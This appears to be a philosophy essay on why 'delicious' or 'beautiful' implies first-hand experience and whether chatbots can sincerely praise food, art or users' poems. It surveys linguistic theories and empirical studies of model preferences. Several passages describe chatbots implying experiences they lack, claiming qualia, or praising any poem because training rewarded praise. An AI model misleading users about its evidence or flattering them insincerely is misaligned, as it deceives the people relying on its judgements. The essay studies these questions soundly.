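"Mary stopped smoking" and "Mary didn't stop smoking" both presuppose that Mary used to smoke. On a common view, a sentence with a false presupposition is neither true nor false. Anand and Korotkova argue that "tasty" carries a presupposition about evidence. We can know directly that it is raining by seeing the rain, or indirectly by inferring it from wet umbrellas. Anand and Korotkova use Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies's term *kernel* for the set K of propositions that someone knows directly. A kernel directly settles whether p if it contains a proposition that entails p or one that entails not-p.

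On their proposal, the sentence "o is tasty" has a truth value for a judge j only if K directly settles whether o is tasty to j. It is then true if o is tasty to j and false otherwise. The judge is the person or animal whose taste is in question, and they assume that the judge can settle this directly only by tasting o. "Must" removes the distinction between direct and indirect knowledge, so "The cake must be delicious" doesn't require anyone to have tasted the cake.

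This accounts for Hobbes, because the judge can be a cat. It is also meant to explain a contrast that Anand and Korotkova think the knowledge-based explanation misses. Someone who has never seen the San Juan Mountains can say that they must be beautiful, but not that they must be beautiful *to her*. When she names herself as the judge, "must" doesn't remove the requirement that she has seen them, because the sentence depends on her own kernel.

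On this account, the condition on meaning fails if the judge is a language model. Nothing the model knows directly could settle whether lobster rolls are tasty to it, so its sentence is neither true nor false, and neither is "The lobster rolls are not delicious." But if the judges are the diners, the condition is satisfied and the model's original sentence is probably true.

Ninan points out that a guest who hasn't tried the crème caramel can believe it is delicious because everyone is raving about it. Anand and Korotkova's account can allow for this if "believe" removes the tasting requirement, as "must" does. But on that account the bare sentence "The crème caramel is delicious" still has no truth value when the guest is the judge. She would then believe that the crème caramel is delicious without believing what that sentence expresses, which is hard to accept. Ninan concludes that a speaker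 must have tasted the thing to assert the sentence, but that the sentence can be true even if she hasn't.

Ninan also finds that the supposed presupposition behaves differently from other presuppositions. "Exactly two students in my class stopped smoking" can be true if the other students never smoked. "Exactly two things on the dessert table are delicious" implies that the speaker has tasted everything on the table, and we can't take it to mean only that she has tasted two things and liked both. Ninan had defended a presuppositional account himself in 2020, which gives these objections some weight.

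The objection about belief seems the more important one for language models. If a model can believe, based on reviews, that the rolls are delicious, we need to be able to call that belief true. It would be strange if the belief were true but the sentence stating it couldn't be, merely because the model left out "I believe".

*The Acquaintance Inference as Scalar Exhaustification* (2022) ties the tasting requirement even more closely to the sentence's meaning by treating it as an entailment. It explains much of the data about negation and other wordings by proposing that the sentence's meaning is obligatorily strengthened. On that view, a chatbot says something false if it calls a lobster roll delicious and means delicious to itself.

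### A special norm for aesthetic statements

Collins, in *A Norm of Aesthetic Assertion and Its Semantic (In)Significance*, thinks the requirement of first-hand experience comes from a norm rather than the meanings of words. He is willing to accept a general norm of assertion such as Williamson's, but adds one for aesthetic statements. A speaker may assert that a thing is beautiful only if she takes pleasure in experiencing it, and only if this pleasure doesn't depend on anything peculiar to her. She can then commend her judgement to everyone. Collins derives this norm from Kant, who thought that someone who calls a thing beautiful demands that others agree.

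In one of Collins's examples, Smith says that Ozu's film *Tokyo Story* is beautiful. He hasn't seen it, but he knows that it does very well in critics' polls. Collins thinks that what Smith says is true but that he isn't in a position to say it. A chatbot that calls the *Judith* magnificent without being given a picture of it is in much the same position. The critics' verdict it relies on may be correct, but the chatbot breaks the norm by making the claim itself.

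A model that is shown a picture and calls it "beautiful" still breaks Collins's norm unless it takes pleasure in what it sees. If the norm also covers "moving", any speaker who says "This poem is moving" without enjoying the poem breaks it too. Briesen's version is easier to satisfy because the speaker only needs to have experienced the object. A model that calls a user's pasted poem moving would break that version only if processing the text doesn't count as experiencing the poem.

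Collins says that his norm doesn't apply to "tasty", because someone who calls ice cream tasty doesn't demand that everyone agree. He therefore needs a separate explanation for the lobster rolls. This seems a disadvantage, since "tasty", "elegant" and "tastes like it contains saffron" all prompt much the same inference, and it would be surprising if they did so for unrelated reasons.

But his account does suggest a difference between the lobster rolls and the *Judith*. A hearer can easily take "tasty" to mean tasty to the diners, but if calling something "magnificent" implies that everyone should agree, it is harder to take that as magnificent only to the critics. Collins imagines someone who says that the Botticellis are beautiful, admits when asked that he has only read a review, and then says instead that they are "apparently" sublime. Collins thinks we can't charitably take him to have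 meant "apparently beautiful" from the start. If so, a hearer who knows that a chatbot hasn't seen the *Judith* can't charitably take it to have meant "apparently magnificent" either.

### What hearers infer from a machine

A user who knows she is talking to a chatbot can't conclude that it has tasted the lobster rolls. If she follows the knowledge-based derivation, she has to reject one of its earlier steps. She might decide that the chatbot is bluffing, that it can know about food without eating, or that it isn't really asserting anything. Or she might take it to be talking about other people's tastes, as parents do in Collins's example when they tell a child "Try it! It's really tasty!"

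When the user has asked for a restaurant recommendation, the other-centred reading seems the most natural. She would infer that other people have eaten the lobster rolls and liked them, and that the chatbot is relying on what they said. If the model has no reviews to draw on and has merely produced a likely word, its answer misleads her about the evidence, even though she never thought it had eaten anything.

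*Robots-Dont-Cry* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2022) provides some evidence about what people think machines can truthfully say. It collected ratings of about 900 two-turn dialogues from nine sources, including Reddit and datasets used to train chatbots. Online workers in the United States were asked to imagine that the reply came from a machine and to rate whether the machine could truthfully give it. Some pictured a futuristic humanoid robot, and others "a friendly chatbot from the year 2027".

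In a study by Gros and colleagues, workers judged about 20% of the Reddit replies impossible for a machine, and about half of a set of sentences written to describe chatbots' invented personas. They rated nearly all the replies in a dataset about tasks such as restaurant reservations as possible. Imagining a humanoid robot rather than a chatbot made only a marginal difference. This suggests that people's doubts weren't mainly about machines lacking bodies, since a humanoid robot has one. The researchers also examined 215 written explanations from workers who had given at least one low or middling rating. Many were unclear, but the most common intelligible reason, given in 25 explanations, was that machines can't have feelings or preferences.

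So even before ChatGPT appeared, many people didn't think a machine could truthfully say whatever a person could. But the survey asked them to consider whether each reply was possible, and a user who wants a recommendation may not stop to consider this. It also asked what a machine could truthfully say, not whether people infer from "delicious" that the speaker has tasted the food. A more direct experiment would show people the sentence "The lobster rolls are delicious", tell some of them that a chatbot wrote it, and ask who they think has tasted the rolls.

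Explicit claims to experience are easier to recognise as false than implied ones. DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, analysed 395 outputs that people had described as humanlike or harmful. In one, Google's Gemini said that it "absolutely" experienced qualia, the felt qualities of experience, when it ate pizza. In another, Meta AI mentioned an air conditioner that it had "never ended up using". If Gemini had only called pizza delicious, it would have implied that it had tasted pizza. A user could have taken that remark to be about other people's experience, but she can't take "when I eat pizza" that way.

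The user could also ask the chatbot whether it has tried the lobster rolls, and its answer might depend on how she asks. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) reports that Claude 4 Opus generally didn't claim subjective experience after prompts that raised the topic of consciousness, but claimed it at very high rates in other conditions. The paper suggests that explicitly mentioning consciousness triggered a disclaimer the model had learned in training. Similarly, a model might freely call food "delicious" and disclaim any experience only when the user mentions tasting. The exchange would then resemble Collins's conversation about the Botticellis.

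### Rules about claims of experience

DeVrio and colleagues describe four rules from Glaese and colleagues, under which a dialogue system should not claim to have a body, to have relationships, to have opinions or emotions, or to be human. The rule about bodies forbids "I ate there last week" but not "The lobster rolls are delicious", which doesn't mention the speaker. The rule about opinions might forbid the second sentence, but it would presumably also forbid calling the prisoners' treatment cruel, which doesn't imply any experience that the system lacks. Neither rule addresses what a sentence *implies* about the speaker's experience, so neither distinguishes calling the lobster rolls delicious from calling the treatment cruel.

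Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant may give opinions that it frames as subjective, but should also recognise that it lacks first-hand human experience. With food, the obvious way to sound subjective suggests that it has such experience. "I find the lobster rolls delicious" names the speaker as the taster, and Anand and Korotkova's examples show that this makes the claim to have tasted them harder to remove. "Most people who eat there love the lobster rolls" also presents the matter as one of taste, without suggesting that the taste is the assistant's.

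### Five ways of rewording the sentence

Small changes to "The lobster rolls at Neptune Oyster are delicious" produce quite different implications about the speaker.

| Wording | What it implies about the speaker | If a chatbot says it |
|---|---|---|
| "The lobster rolls aren't delicious." | She has tasted one. | Misleading, unless the user takes it to be about other diners |
| "The lobster rolls must be delicious." | She hasn't tasted one and is inferring from other evidence. | Accurate, if it has such evidence |
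| "I hear the lobster rolls are delicious." | She is relying on other people's word. | Accurate, if its sources include reviews |
| "I find the lobster rolls delicious." | She has tasted one and liked it. | False, and an other-centred reading can't help |
| "You'll find the lobster rolls delicious." | She expects the hearer to taste one and like it, whether or not she has. | Reasonable, if it knows something about the user's tastes |

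A chatbot can sound confident that a dish is delicious without implying that it has tasted it. Anand and Korotkova include "obviously" and "certainly", along with "probably" and "might", among the words that remove the inference. If a restaurant's lobster rolls have good enough reviews, a chatbot can be confident that they are delicious, provided it makes clear that it is relying on those reviews.

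## Evaluative statements as expressions of liking

Ninan now thinks that someone who calls lobster rolls delicious is expressing a liking for their taste. This would explain why we assume she has tasted one, since nobody can like the taste of something she has never tasted. The explanation is a form of expressivism, the view that evaluative statements express an attitude and don't primarily describe a fact. On this view, reading more reviews would never entitle a chatbot to say "delicious" as a diner does, because the reviews would give it more evidence but not the liking it lacks.

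### Praise as a relative of thanks

Franzén classes "The lobster rolls are tasty" with the speech acts that Searle called expressives, such as thanking and apologising. He thinks a person who calls lobster rolls tasty expresses a liking for their taste. She is sincere only if she likes it, just as an apology is sincere only if the speaker feels regret. We normally assume speakers are sincere, so we conclude that she likes the taste and therefore that she has tasted them.

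This works only if liking something requires having experienced it. Franzén points out that it is odd to say "I adore St Mark's basilica, but I've never seen it", just as it is odd to call the basilica beautiful and then say you've never seen it. The first remark is about the speaker's feelings and doesn't say that the building has any aesthetic quality, so the knowledge-based account would need a separate explanation for why it sounds odd. Franzén can explain both remarks in the same way.

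He also notes that we can often perform a speech act by mentioning the mental state that would make it sincere. "I want you to close the door" usually works as a request, and "I wonder what time it is" as a question. In the same way, "I like the taste of these lobster rolls!" performs roughly the same speech act as "These lobster rolls are tasty." If he is right, a developer who doesn't want its chatbot to pretend to have feelings can't avoid this by replacing "I like your poem" with "Your poem is lovely."

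"Liking" is a simplification. In Franzén's example, someone who calls a film's ending overwhelmingly sad implies that she has seen the film, but not that the ending is good or bad. He suggests that different words express different feelings, so "This poem is moving" would presumably express being moved.

### What a speaker's experience has to settle

Willer and Kennedy (2019), in *Assertion, Expression, Experience*, give "Sea urchin is tasty" an ordinary meaning, with conditions under which it is true. They add that a speaker may assert it only if the speaker's own experiences settle whether sea urchin is tasty.

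They state the rule using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Take all the worlds that a conversation leaves open, and put two worlds in the same cell if nothing in the speaker's experience tells them apart. A proposition p, understood as the set of worlds where it is true, is grounded in her experience if every cell s meets this condition:

s ∩ p = ∅ or s ⊆ p

In other words, no cell may contain both worlds where p is true and worlds where it is false.

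Suppose the only open question is whether sea urchin is tasty. A diner who has eaten and enjoyed it can tell worlds where it is tasty from worlds where it isn't, so they fall into separate cells and she may say that it is tasty. Someone who has only read reviews may firmly believe that it is tasty, but her experiences fit either possibility, so all the worlds fall into one mixed cell and she can say neither that it is tasty nor that it is not. If she says that it "must be" tasty, the rule requires only that her beliefs settle the matter. A chatbot that has never eaten anything would have a mixed cell for every dish. On an other-centred reading, however, the diners' experiences are the ones that count, and these may well settle the question.

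Willer and Kennedy treat moral words similarly, except that the norms a speaker accepts have to settle whether the word applies. One problem is that a villain like Professor Moriarty might conclude that stealing is wrong and not care. They borrow a reply from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, whose example is a cad who doesn't care whether serenading a woman amounts to harassing her. The cad can predict how other people would classify the serenade, and he can role-play in a discussion of it, but if he earnestly took sides, it would be puzzling what he was doing. His use of the word depends on how people who do care use it.

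Sceptics say something close to this about language models, which they describe as predicting text or playing a part. If they are right, a chatbot that calls the treatment of the prisoners cruel is relying on other people's disapproval. But the chatbot's lack of experience wouldn't show that the sceptics are right, because Gibbard allows that people can come to accept moral norms on testimony.

Ninan's version, which he calls lightweight, also keeps a fairly standard account of what sentences mean, but adds a supervaluational account of assertion. Under supervaluation, we check whether a sentence is true on every admissible way of settling an unsettled matter. Treating the deliciousness of untried dishes as unsettled explains some of the sentences that caused trouble for the knowledge-based account. "Either the crème caramel is delicious or it isn't" is true however we settle the matter,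 so a person who hasn't tried it can say so. But a person who hasn't tried every dessert can't say "Nothing on the dessert table is delicious", because an untried one might turn out to be delicious. A chatbot could therefore assert the first sentence but not the second.

### Two acts in one sentence

In *The Acquaintance Inference and Hybrid Expressivism*, Briesen (2023) argues that someone who says "X is beautiful" performs two speech acts at once. She asserts that X has a certain property, as she would by saying "X is red". She also expresses the state she was in when she experienced X, as she would by exclaiming "Oh, how beautiful!"

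Briesen connects the two acts by analysing beauty as a disposition. X is beautiful if and only if it is disposed to evoke a mental state M in subjects S under suitable conditions C, such as good light and proper attention. A speaker who calls X beautiful asserts that X has this disposition and also expresses M. Since she can be in M only by experiencing X, we infer that she has experienced it. But X can be beautiful even if nobody has experienced it. For example, a diamond that stays buried in a mountain forever may still have the disposition.

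One reason to think evaluative statements involve assertion is that we sometimes have to take them back. Suppose a visitor calls a painting beautiful and then learns that she has taken a drug that alters perception. She would naturally say that perhaps the painting isn't really beautiful, though she likes how it looks right now. But someone who cries "Ouch!" needn't withdraw anything when she learns that a drug has lowered her pain tolerance.

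In *Aesthetic Judgments, Evaluative Content, and (Hybrid) Expressivism*, Briesen (2023) gives another reason, which starts from a puzzle in Kant. If everyone else finds a painting ugly, I seem to have good reason to be less confident that it is beautiful, and to look again. But it doesn't seem legitimate for me to start calling it ugly just because they do. Briesen explains that I can revise my belief in response to what other people say, but I can't stop liking the painting merely because they disagree.

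The theory is harder to apply to "X is not beautiful", which also implies that the speaker has experienced X. For this sentence to express a state that requires experience, Briesen has to suppose that things that aren't beautiful evoke a distinctive state. He counts this as a disadvantage of his view. People often use "not beautiful" to mean "ugly", and ugly things plausibly do evoke such a state, but a dull office carpet may be neither beautiful nor ugly. Willer and Kennedy's rule handles negation better because it requires the same experiences to settle whether X is beautiful, whatever the answer.

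### How closely "beautiful" goes with liking

Briesen's view predicts that it sounds contradictory to call something beautiful and add that one doesn't like how it looks. In *I like how it looks but it is not beautiful*, Muth, Briesen and Carbon (2020) tested sentences like this. They asked 40 people in Bamberg, 30 of them psychology students, to rate how contradictory 56 German sentences sounded, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very). Half the sentences were about art, such as a painting or a song, and half about other objects, such as a lamp or a jacket.

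The averages below are approximate. They follow from the overall averages and the differences between sentences that Muth and colleagues report.

| Sentence | Art | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| "X is beautiful, but I don't like how it looks." | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| "I like how X looks, but it is not beautiful." | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| "X is elegant, but I don't like how it looks." | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| "X is dynamic, but I don't like how it looks." | 1.8 | 2.1 |

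So "beautiful" conveys liking much more strongly than "elegant" or "dynamic" does. The paper sometimes swaps its labels for the "elegant" and "dynamic" sentences, but this doesn't change that result. People also found it easier to accept liking without beauty than beauty without liking, which suggests they don't equate the two. Muth and colleagues gave the same sentences to 13 graphic design students, but considered the group too small for statistical tests.

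Participants were told to count a sentence as contradictory if it sounded absurd or strange in any way. The ratings therefore measure oddness, and some of the differences between them may have causes other than contradiction. For example, a sentence that calls a jacket "dynamic" may sound odd because few people describe jackets that way.

The results also don't show that "beautiful" *expresses* liking. They would look much the same if "X is beautiful" meant, in part, that the speaker likes how X looks. Briesen rejects this alternative with an argument about evidence. Suppose a man says that a house isn't beautiful and, when asked whether he is sure, replies that he is very sure because he doesn't like how it looks. His reply would be conclusive if the sentence were partly about his own liking, but it is obviously a poor reason. This argument supports expressivism more strongly than the ratings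 do, though the ratings make it more credible that there is something to explain.

If "elegant" conveys less liking than "beautiful", then how much liking a chatbot's statement expresses depends partly on the adjective. Calling a user's poem "tightly structured" probably expresses very little liking, while "magnificent" and "delicious" seem at least as closely tied to liking as "beautiful" is. "Witty" may be in between, since it seems less odd to say that a remark was witty but that one didn't care for it.

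### "If it is beautiful, she will buy it"

The standard objection to expressivism is known as the Frege–Geach problem, after the philosophers Gottlob Frege and Peter Geach. It begins with a simple argument:

1. If the vase is beautiful, Erica will buy it.
2. The vase is beautiful.
3. So Erica will buy it.

The argument is clearly valid. But someone who says (1) isn't expressing a liking for the vase and needn't have seen it. If expressing a liking were the whole meaning of "The vase is beautiful" in (2), the same words would have to mean something else in (1). The argument would then be invalid, like one that uses "bank" to mean a riverside in one line and a lender in the next.

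Simon Blackburn replies with a theory of meaning that matches sentences with mental states, and complex sentences with combinations of them. Briesen objects that this gives up truth-conditional semantics, the well-developed method of explaining what sentences mean by saying when they are true. Gibbard keeps more of that method by evaluating a sentence relative to a pair, (w, n), of a possible world and a norm. But on his view the speaker expresses her acceptance of a norm. If she can accept a norm about vases on a friend's word, as Gibbard allows for moral norms, we can no longer explain why she must have seen the vase.

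The newer theories avoid the problem because they don't treat liking as the word's whole meaning. Willer and Kennedy hold that "tasty" has the same content in an "if" clause as in a plain statement, but that only the plain statement requires experience. Briesen says a speaker expresses liking if and only if she also asserts that the thing is beautiful. Someone who says (1) doesn't assert this, so she expresses no liking, but "beautiful" ascribes the same disposition in (1) as in (2). He doubts whether theories like Willer and Kennedy's, which were designed for words like "tasty", can explain why "beautiful" conveys liking.

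I think these replies succeed, but they leave expressivism with a more modest claim. If "beautiful" has a content that we can reason about without liking anything, we can presumably also believe that content without liking anything. Franzén recognises that this is a problem for expressivists who hold that the belief that a film is good just *is* a favourable feeling. We can believe that a film is good before we have seen it, when we can't yet have the feeling. The hybrid view avoids this problem because it treats the belief and the liking as separate states.

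The hybrid view also makes sense of a model that has come to believe, from what critics wrote, that the *Judith* is beautiful. The model could draw valid conclusions from this belief. Its only mistake would be to say "The *Judith* is beautiful" without qualification, because that sentence also expresses a liking.

### Two senses of "express"

Whether a chatbot's praise expresses liking depends partly on what we mean by "express". In what we might call the *showing* sense, an utterance expresses an attitude only if it comes from that attitude and shows it. A child who bites into a strawberry and cries "Yum!" expresses pleasure in this sense. In the *conventional* sense, an utterance expresses whatever state the rules for using it require the speaker to be in, even if she is not in that state.

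Suppose a man says "Congratulations!" to a colleague who got the promotion he wanted, while wishing that she had failed. He has no pleasure to show, but he still expresses pleasure in the conventional sense, which is why he is being insincere. Searle, whom Franzén quotes, used "express" in this way when he wrote that even an insincere speaker "nonetheless expresses" the belief, regret or pleasure in question.

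Briesen needs the conventional sense too. Someone can call a sunset beautiful a week after watching it, when she no longer feels anything about it. Her remark could hardly express a past state if expressing a state required being in it at the time. Following the philosopher Mark Schroeder, Briesen replies that a rule, not a cause, connects the words to the state. The rule for "Ouch!" is to say it only if you are in pain, and the rule for "X is beautiful" is to say it only if you are or have been in M.

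Under this rule, a jaded reviewer who no longer enjoys any painting may still be sincere when she calls a painting beautiful if it delighted her thirty years ago. She can't sincerely call a painting beautiful if she has just seen it for the first time and felt nothing. Briesen leaves out "or have been" in his other paper, and under that version she might not be sincere about either painting.

Suppose a language model has no likings and tells a user, "This poem is moving." In the showing sense, it has expressed nothing, because no liking produced the sentence. In the conventional sense, it has expressed the state of being moved, but not sincerely. Two people could agree about everything that happened inside the model and still disagree about whether it expressed appreciation, because they were using "express" in different senses.

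A user who shares a poem probably cares about the showing sense, since she wants to know whether the poem affected her reader. For the model's praise to show a liking, the model would need to have something like a liking, and the praise would have to come from it. If the model would have praised any poem because training had rewarded praise, then its praise wouldn't show what it thought of hers. Similarly, a teacher may love a pupil's story and still write "Lovely!" on it out of habit, as she does on every other story in the pile.

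### Can a speaker be insincere about a liking it could never have?

It may seem unfair to call a chatbot insincere for lacking a state it could never have. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, sort chatbots' utterances into kinds of speech act and argue that we should judge different kinds by different standards. If a chatbot says that it is raining in London, we can check the weather. If it tells a user to seek therapy, we can ask whether therapy would serve a goal the user has reason to pursue. We can apply both standards without deciding whether the chatbot has a mind, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel remain agnostic about that.

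Sincerity is harder to judge in this way because it depends on the speaker's state. One might therefore say that calling a chatbot's praise insincere is a category error. Briesen's example of Mahler's Fifth Symphony shows how this could be right. The symphony is neither visually beautiful nor visually plain, because we can't see it. Perhaps a chatbot's "delicious" is likewise neither sincere nor insincere.

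Calling a speaker insincere isn't a category error just because the speaker could never have had the attitude expressed. If a woman born without a sense of smell tells a friend that his cologne smells wonderful, her compliment is insincere, even though she has never enjoyed a smell and never will. She may be more clearly insincere than someone with a cold, who might be guessing from how the cologne smelled last week.

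A musical greeting card that plays "Congratulations!" can't be pleased for anyone either, but nobody would call the card insincere, though its sender might be. Unlike the woman, the card doesn't know what its words convey or that it lacks the state they convey. Whether a speaker can be insincere therefore depends on whether it can understand what it is conveying and choose to convey it anyway, not on whether it could have had the liking.

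If language models have no beliefs or aims, they are like the card, and it would be a category error to call their praise insincere. If capable models do have some beliefs, as the experiments on predicting their answers suggest, they may be more like the woman. A model might represent that it has never tasted anything and that "delicious" implies otherwise, and still choose the word because users like warm replies. That seems insincere. A model that used the word only because diners do, without representing what it implied, would not meet the condition for sincerity but wouldn't be pretending.

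A chatbot could also avoid insincerity if the convention were different for machines. "Dear Sir" no longer expresses affection, so a letter writer who uses it without feeling any is not insincere. Similarly, if users came to hear a chatbot's "delicious" only as a report of what diners think, the word would no longer express the chatbot's liking, even in the conventional sense. This may already be true of restaurant recommendations. It seems less likely when a user pastes in a poem about her father's death and the chatbot replies that it is deeply moving. No critics have read her poem, so the chatbot has no other reader's response to report.

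## Whether language models have likings to express

When a chatbot tells a user that her poem about her father's death is deeply moving, the praise can express a liking only if the model has one. Nobody knows how to check a language model for pleasant feelings. But likings also affect what people do, and researchers can look for a state in the model that affects its behavior in similar ways.

### What a liking does

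Suppose a woman likes the lobster rolls at Neptune Oyster. She orders them when she could have something else, and she will stand in line for them. She still likes them next week, and she would choose them whether the menu called them rolls or sandwiches. If the kitchen switches to frozen lobster, she likes them less. We can say that a system has a *functional liking* for a thing if it has a state that

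- steers its choices towards the thing, even at some cost;
- persists over time and across different ways of describing the options; and
- responds to the thing's features, so that it weakens if the thing gets worse.

A *felt* liking normally does all this and also involves pleasure. A language model might have functional likings without felt ones.

Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, takes a similar approach to valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a mental state. He calls a state functionally valenced if it has the causes and effects of pleasant or unpleasant states, whether or not it is conscious. He warns that other states can easily look like valence from the outside. An addict may want a drug badly but get little pleasure from it. A cool-headed chess player can track how well she is doing without feeling much about it. An actor can play a man in pain while feeling fine.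 Similarly, a model that reliably chooses one poem over another may only want that poem, judge it better, or play a character who likes it.

The three conditions don't exclude all of these possibilities, since a settled want could meet them. They are useful mainly because a model that fails them probably has no liking of either kind.

### Rating photographs

In *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi compared three models' responses to 347 photographs with those of 511 people. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all frontier models in June 2025. The human responses came from an earlier study, in which each person saw 18 of the photographs and at least 12 people rated each one. People and models scored each photograph's beauty from 1 to 9, reported emotions from a list of 32, and answered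 a question about the body.

The models' beauty ratings followed people's closely. The line that best fits the averages is

models' rating = 0.97 × people's rating + 1.36.

If people rated one photograph a point higher than another, the models typically did too, but the models' ratings were consistently about 1.3 to 1.4 points higher than people's. The models' average was also closer to the human average than a typical person's rating was. Appealing content mattered more than composition, light or colour in both people's and models' ratings.

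Beauty was associated with much the same emotions in people and in the models. Photographs rated more beautiful also scored higher on joy, admiration and satisfaction, and lower on disgust and disappointment. The differences included awe, which was linked to beauty in all the models but not in people, and craving, which had no clear link in people, a negative one in GPT-4o and a positive one in Claude and Gemini.

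The results for the body differed much more. People tended to report more sensation in the upper abdomen when a photograph was beautiful. The models mostly showed no such link and gave lower scores to the hands and feet for more beautiful photographs. Abe and colleagues suggest that people rarely describe inner bodily sensations precisely, so a model can't learn much about them from text. They also suggest that training may have discouraged the models from talking as if they had bodies. In its 2023 constitution for Claude, which they quote, Anthropic told the model to prefer responses that didn't imply it had a body or feelings.

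But the people and the models answered different questions. The people clicked on a picture of a body to show where they felt something. The models received a list of seven body parts and gave a whole number for each part that they *associated* with the photograph. A system without a body could sensibly give the feet a high number for a picture of a footpath, and we would learn nothing about sensations from its answer. Abe and colleagues then converted each set of answers into shares of a total, so if a model associated beautiful pictures with the head, its shares for the hands and feet would automatically be smaller. They describe the difference in method as slight, but it could explain much of the result. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the models lack a bodily response to beauty, or even that they are bad at predicting ours.

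The agreement about beauty is hard to interpret for a different reason. We would expect it if the models had fairly ordinary taste in photographs, but also if they had no taste and had only learned what people say about photographs like these. Their closeness to the average slightly favours the second explanation, because someone with their own tastes usually departs from the average somewhere. This is weak evidence, though, because averaging several models' answers would hide their individual quirks.

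Studies of emotional ratings raise the same difficulty. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and four other models rate words and images that people had already rated. GPT-4o's ratings of words for happiness and other basic emotions correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation was 0.90 for how pleasant the words were, but only 0.79 for arousal, or how stirring they were.

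A typical prompt asked the model to rate the word "respectful" for happiness on a scale from 1 to 5. Someone in an excellent mood can still give "funeral" a 1, so the answers are judgements about words and needn't report how the rater feels. Ogg and colleagues also ran each model 20 times and found that the runs agreed with one another more than people did. This agreement would be expected if every run estimated the same human average, but it is weak evidence either way, because one person who answered 20 times would presumably also agree with herself more than 20 people agree with each other.

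### Choices that cost something

A model does not have to act on a rating it gives, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models from ten providers choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 40 or 80 temperatures to Celsius, or writing 8 or 16 metaphors. For the same amount of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. The gap was larger in more capable models.

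In another, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora. Wang and colleagues wrote the others to elicit the kind of text that models produce when they are free to write anything, which is mostly contemplative essays on subjects like memory and attention. Nearly every model chose these "leisure" questions most often. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite kinds of question was typically over 600 points on the Elo scale, which turns the results of many pairings into a single score. A 600-point lead means being chosen about 97% of the time.

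All 20 models tended to avoid questions that asked for ethical judgements or for recommendations of products and services. Questions of these kinds lead a chatbot to call the treatment of prisoners cruel or a lobster roll delicious. But a critic may hate writing reviews and still love food, so a model's reluctance to recommend a restaurant doesn't show whether it likes the food.

It is also unclear what burden the choices place on the models. A person who converts 80 temperatures gives up time and gets bored. Wang and colleagues measure effort by the number of tokens a model produces, but they acknowledge that this may not capture a model's exertion, if models exert themselves at all.

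Some models' choices also depended heavily on which option came first. More capable models seemed more coherent, in that they less often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Excluding the models that strongly favoured one position weakened this trend for the Quora questions and made it statistically insignificant for a third set of choices, between tasks from different occupations. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) argues that a model can be capable of reasoning without being a coherent chooser. It notes that someone could exploit a model that made circular choices to extract money from the person it was acting for. Such choices would also be poor evidence of a liking, because there would be no fact about which option the model liked most.

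People often work harder for something they like. According to Wang and colleagues, Zhou and Ackerman tried using models' preferences as an incentive for better work, and found no reliable effect. This is some reason to doubt that a model's preferences do everything that likings do in people.

Ren and colleagues, whose study Williams discusses, showed models pairs of transcripts, laid out as if the model had taken part in them, and asked "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" Separately, they gave models a tool for ending a conversation. The models were more likely to end the kinds of conversation they tended to rank as less happy, rather like a person walking out of a film she isn't enjoying.

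Williams points out that this relationship was much stronger in some models than in others. He also suggests that it could have another explanation, since a model that has learned that certain topics are inappropriate might both end the conversation and describe it as sad. The question about happiness also presupposes that the model can be happy, which might prompt it to play a character who can.

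Ren and colleagues didn't test whether models would prolong the conversations they ranked highly. That test matters more here, because a reader who likes a poem usually wants to read on or come back to it.

### Emotion concepts inside the network

Researchers can also change something inside a model and see whether its choices change. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this at Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics about characters who felt that emotion. They averaged the model's internal activity over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across emotions. They call the resulting direction in the model's activity an emotion vector.

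They then asked the model to choose one activity from every possible pair in a list of 64. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465 on the Elo scale, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. The model tended to prefer activities whose descriptions activated the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71) and to avoid those that activated the "hostile" one (−0.74).

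Next, Sofroniew and colleagues added an emotion vector to the network's activations while it read the descriptions of half the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. An activity with a 212-point lead over another is preferred about 77% of the time. Across the 35 emotions they tried, the vectors that were associated with preference in the first experiment also tended to shift it in the second (a correlation of 0.85).

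This is good evidence that something connected with the concept of bliss helps determine what the model chooses. Sofroniew and colleagues speak of "functional emotions" and stress that these don't imply any subjective experience. They also found no persistent activity in the network that amounted to an emotional state of the Assistant. That would be a serious problem for the claim that the model has moods, but it matters less for the claim that it has likings. A woman who likes lobster rolls is disposed to respond in a certain way when she comes across one, even if she feels nothing about them the rest of the day. A network's weights could store a similar disposition.

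*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) questions whether the vectors represent emotions, arguing that the method can't tell an emotion from the situations that usually accompany it. A "joy" vector, for example, might partly track weddings and good exam results.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tried to detect emotions in similar stories with a much cruder tool. He gave each word a fixed list of numbers that reflects which other words it tends to appear with, then averaged these lists over each story, ignoring word order. The averages distinguished stories about each of 12 emotions from the rest with scores of 0.84 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though the stories never named the emotion. These averages don't feel or like anything, so being able to read an emotion off a model's activity isn't enough to show that the model has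 an emotional state. But Barenholtz's comparison doesn't cover causal findings, so it doesn't undermine the result that adding a vector changes the model's choices.

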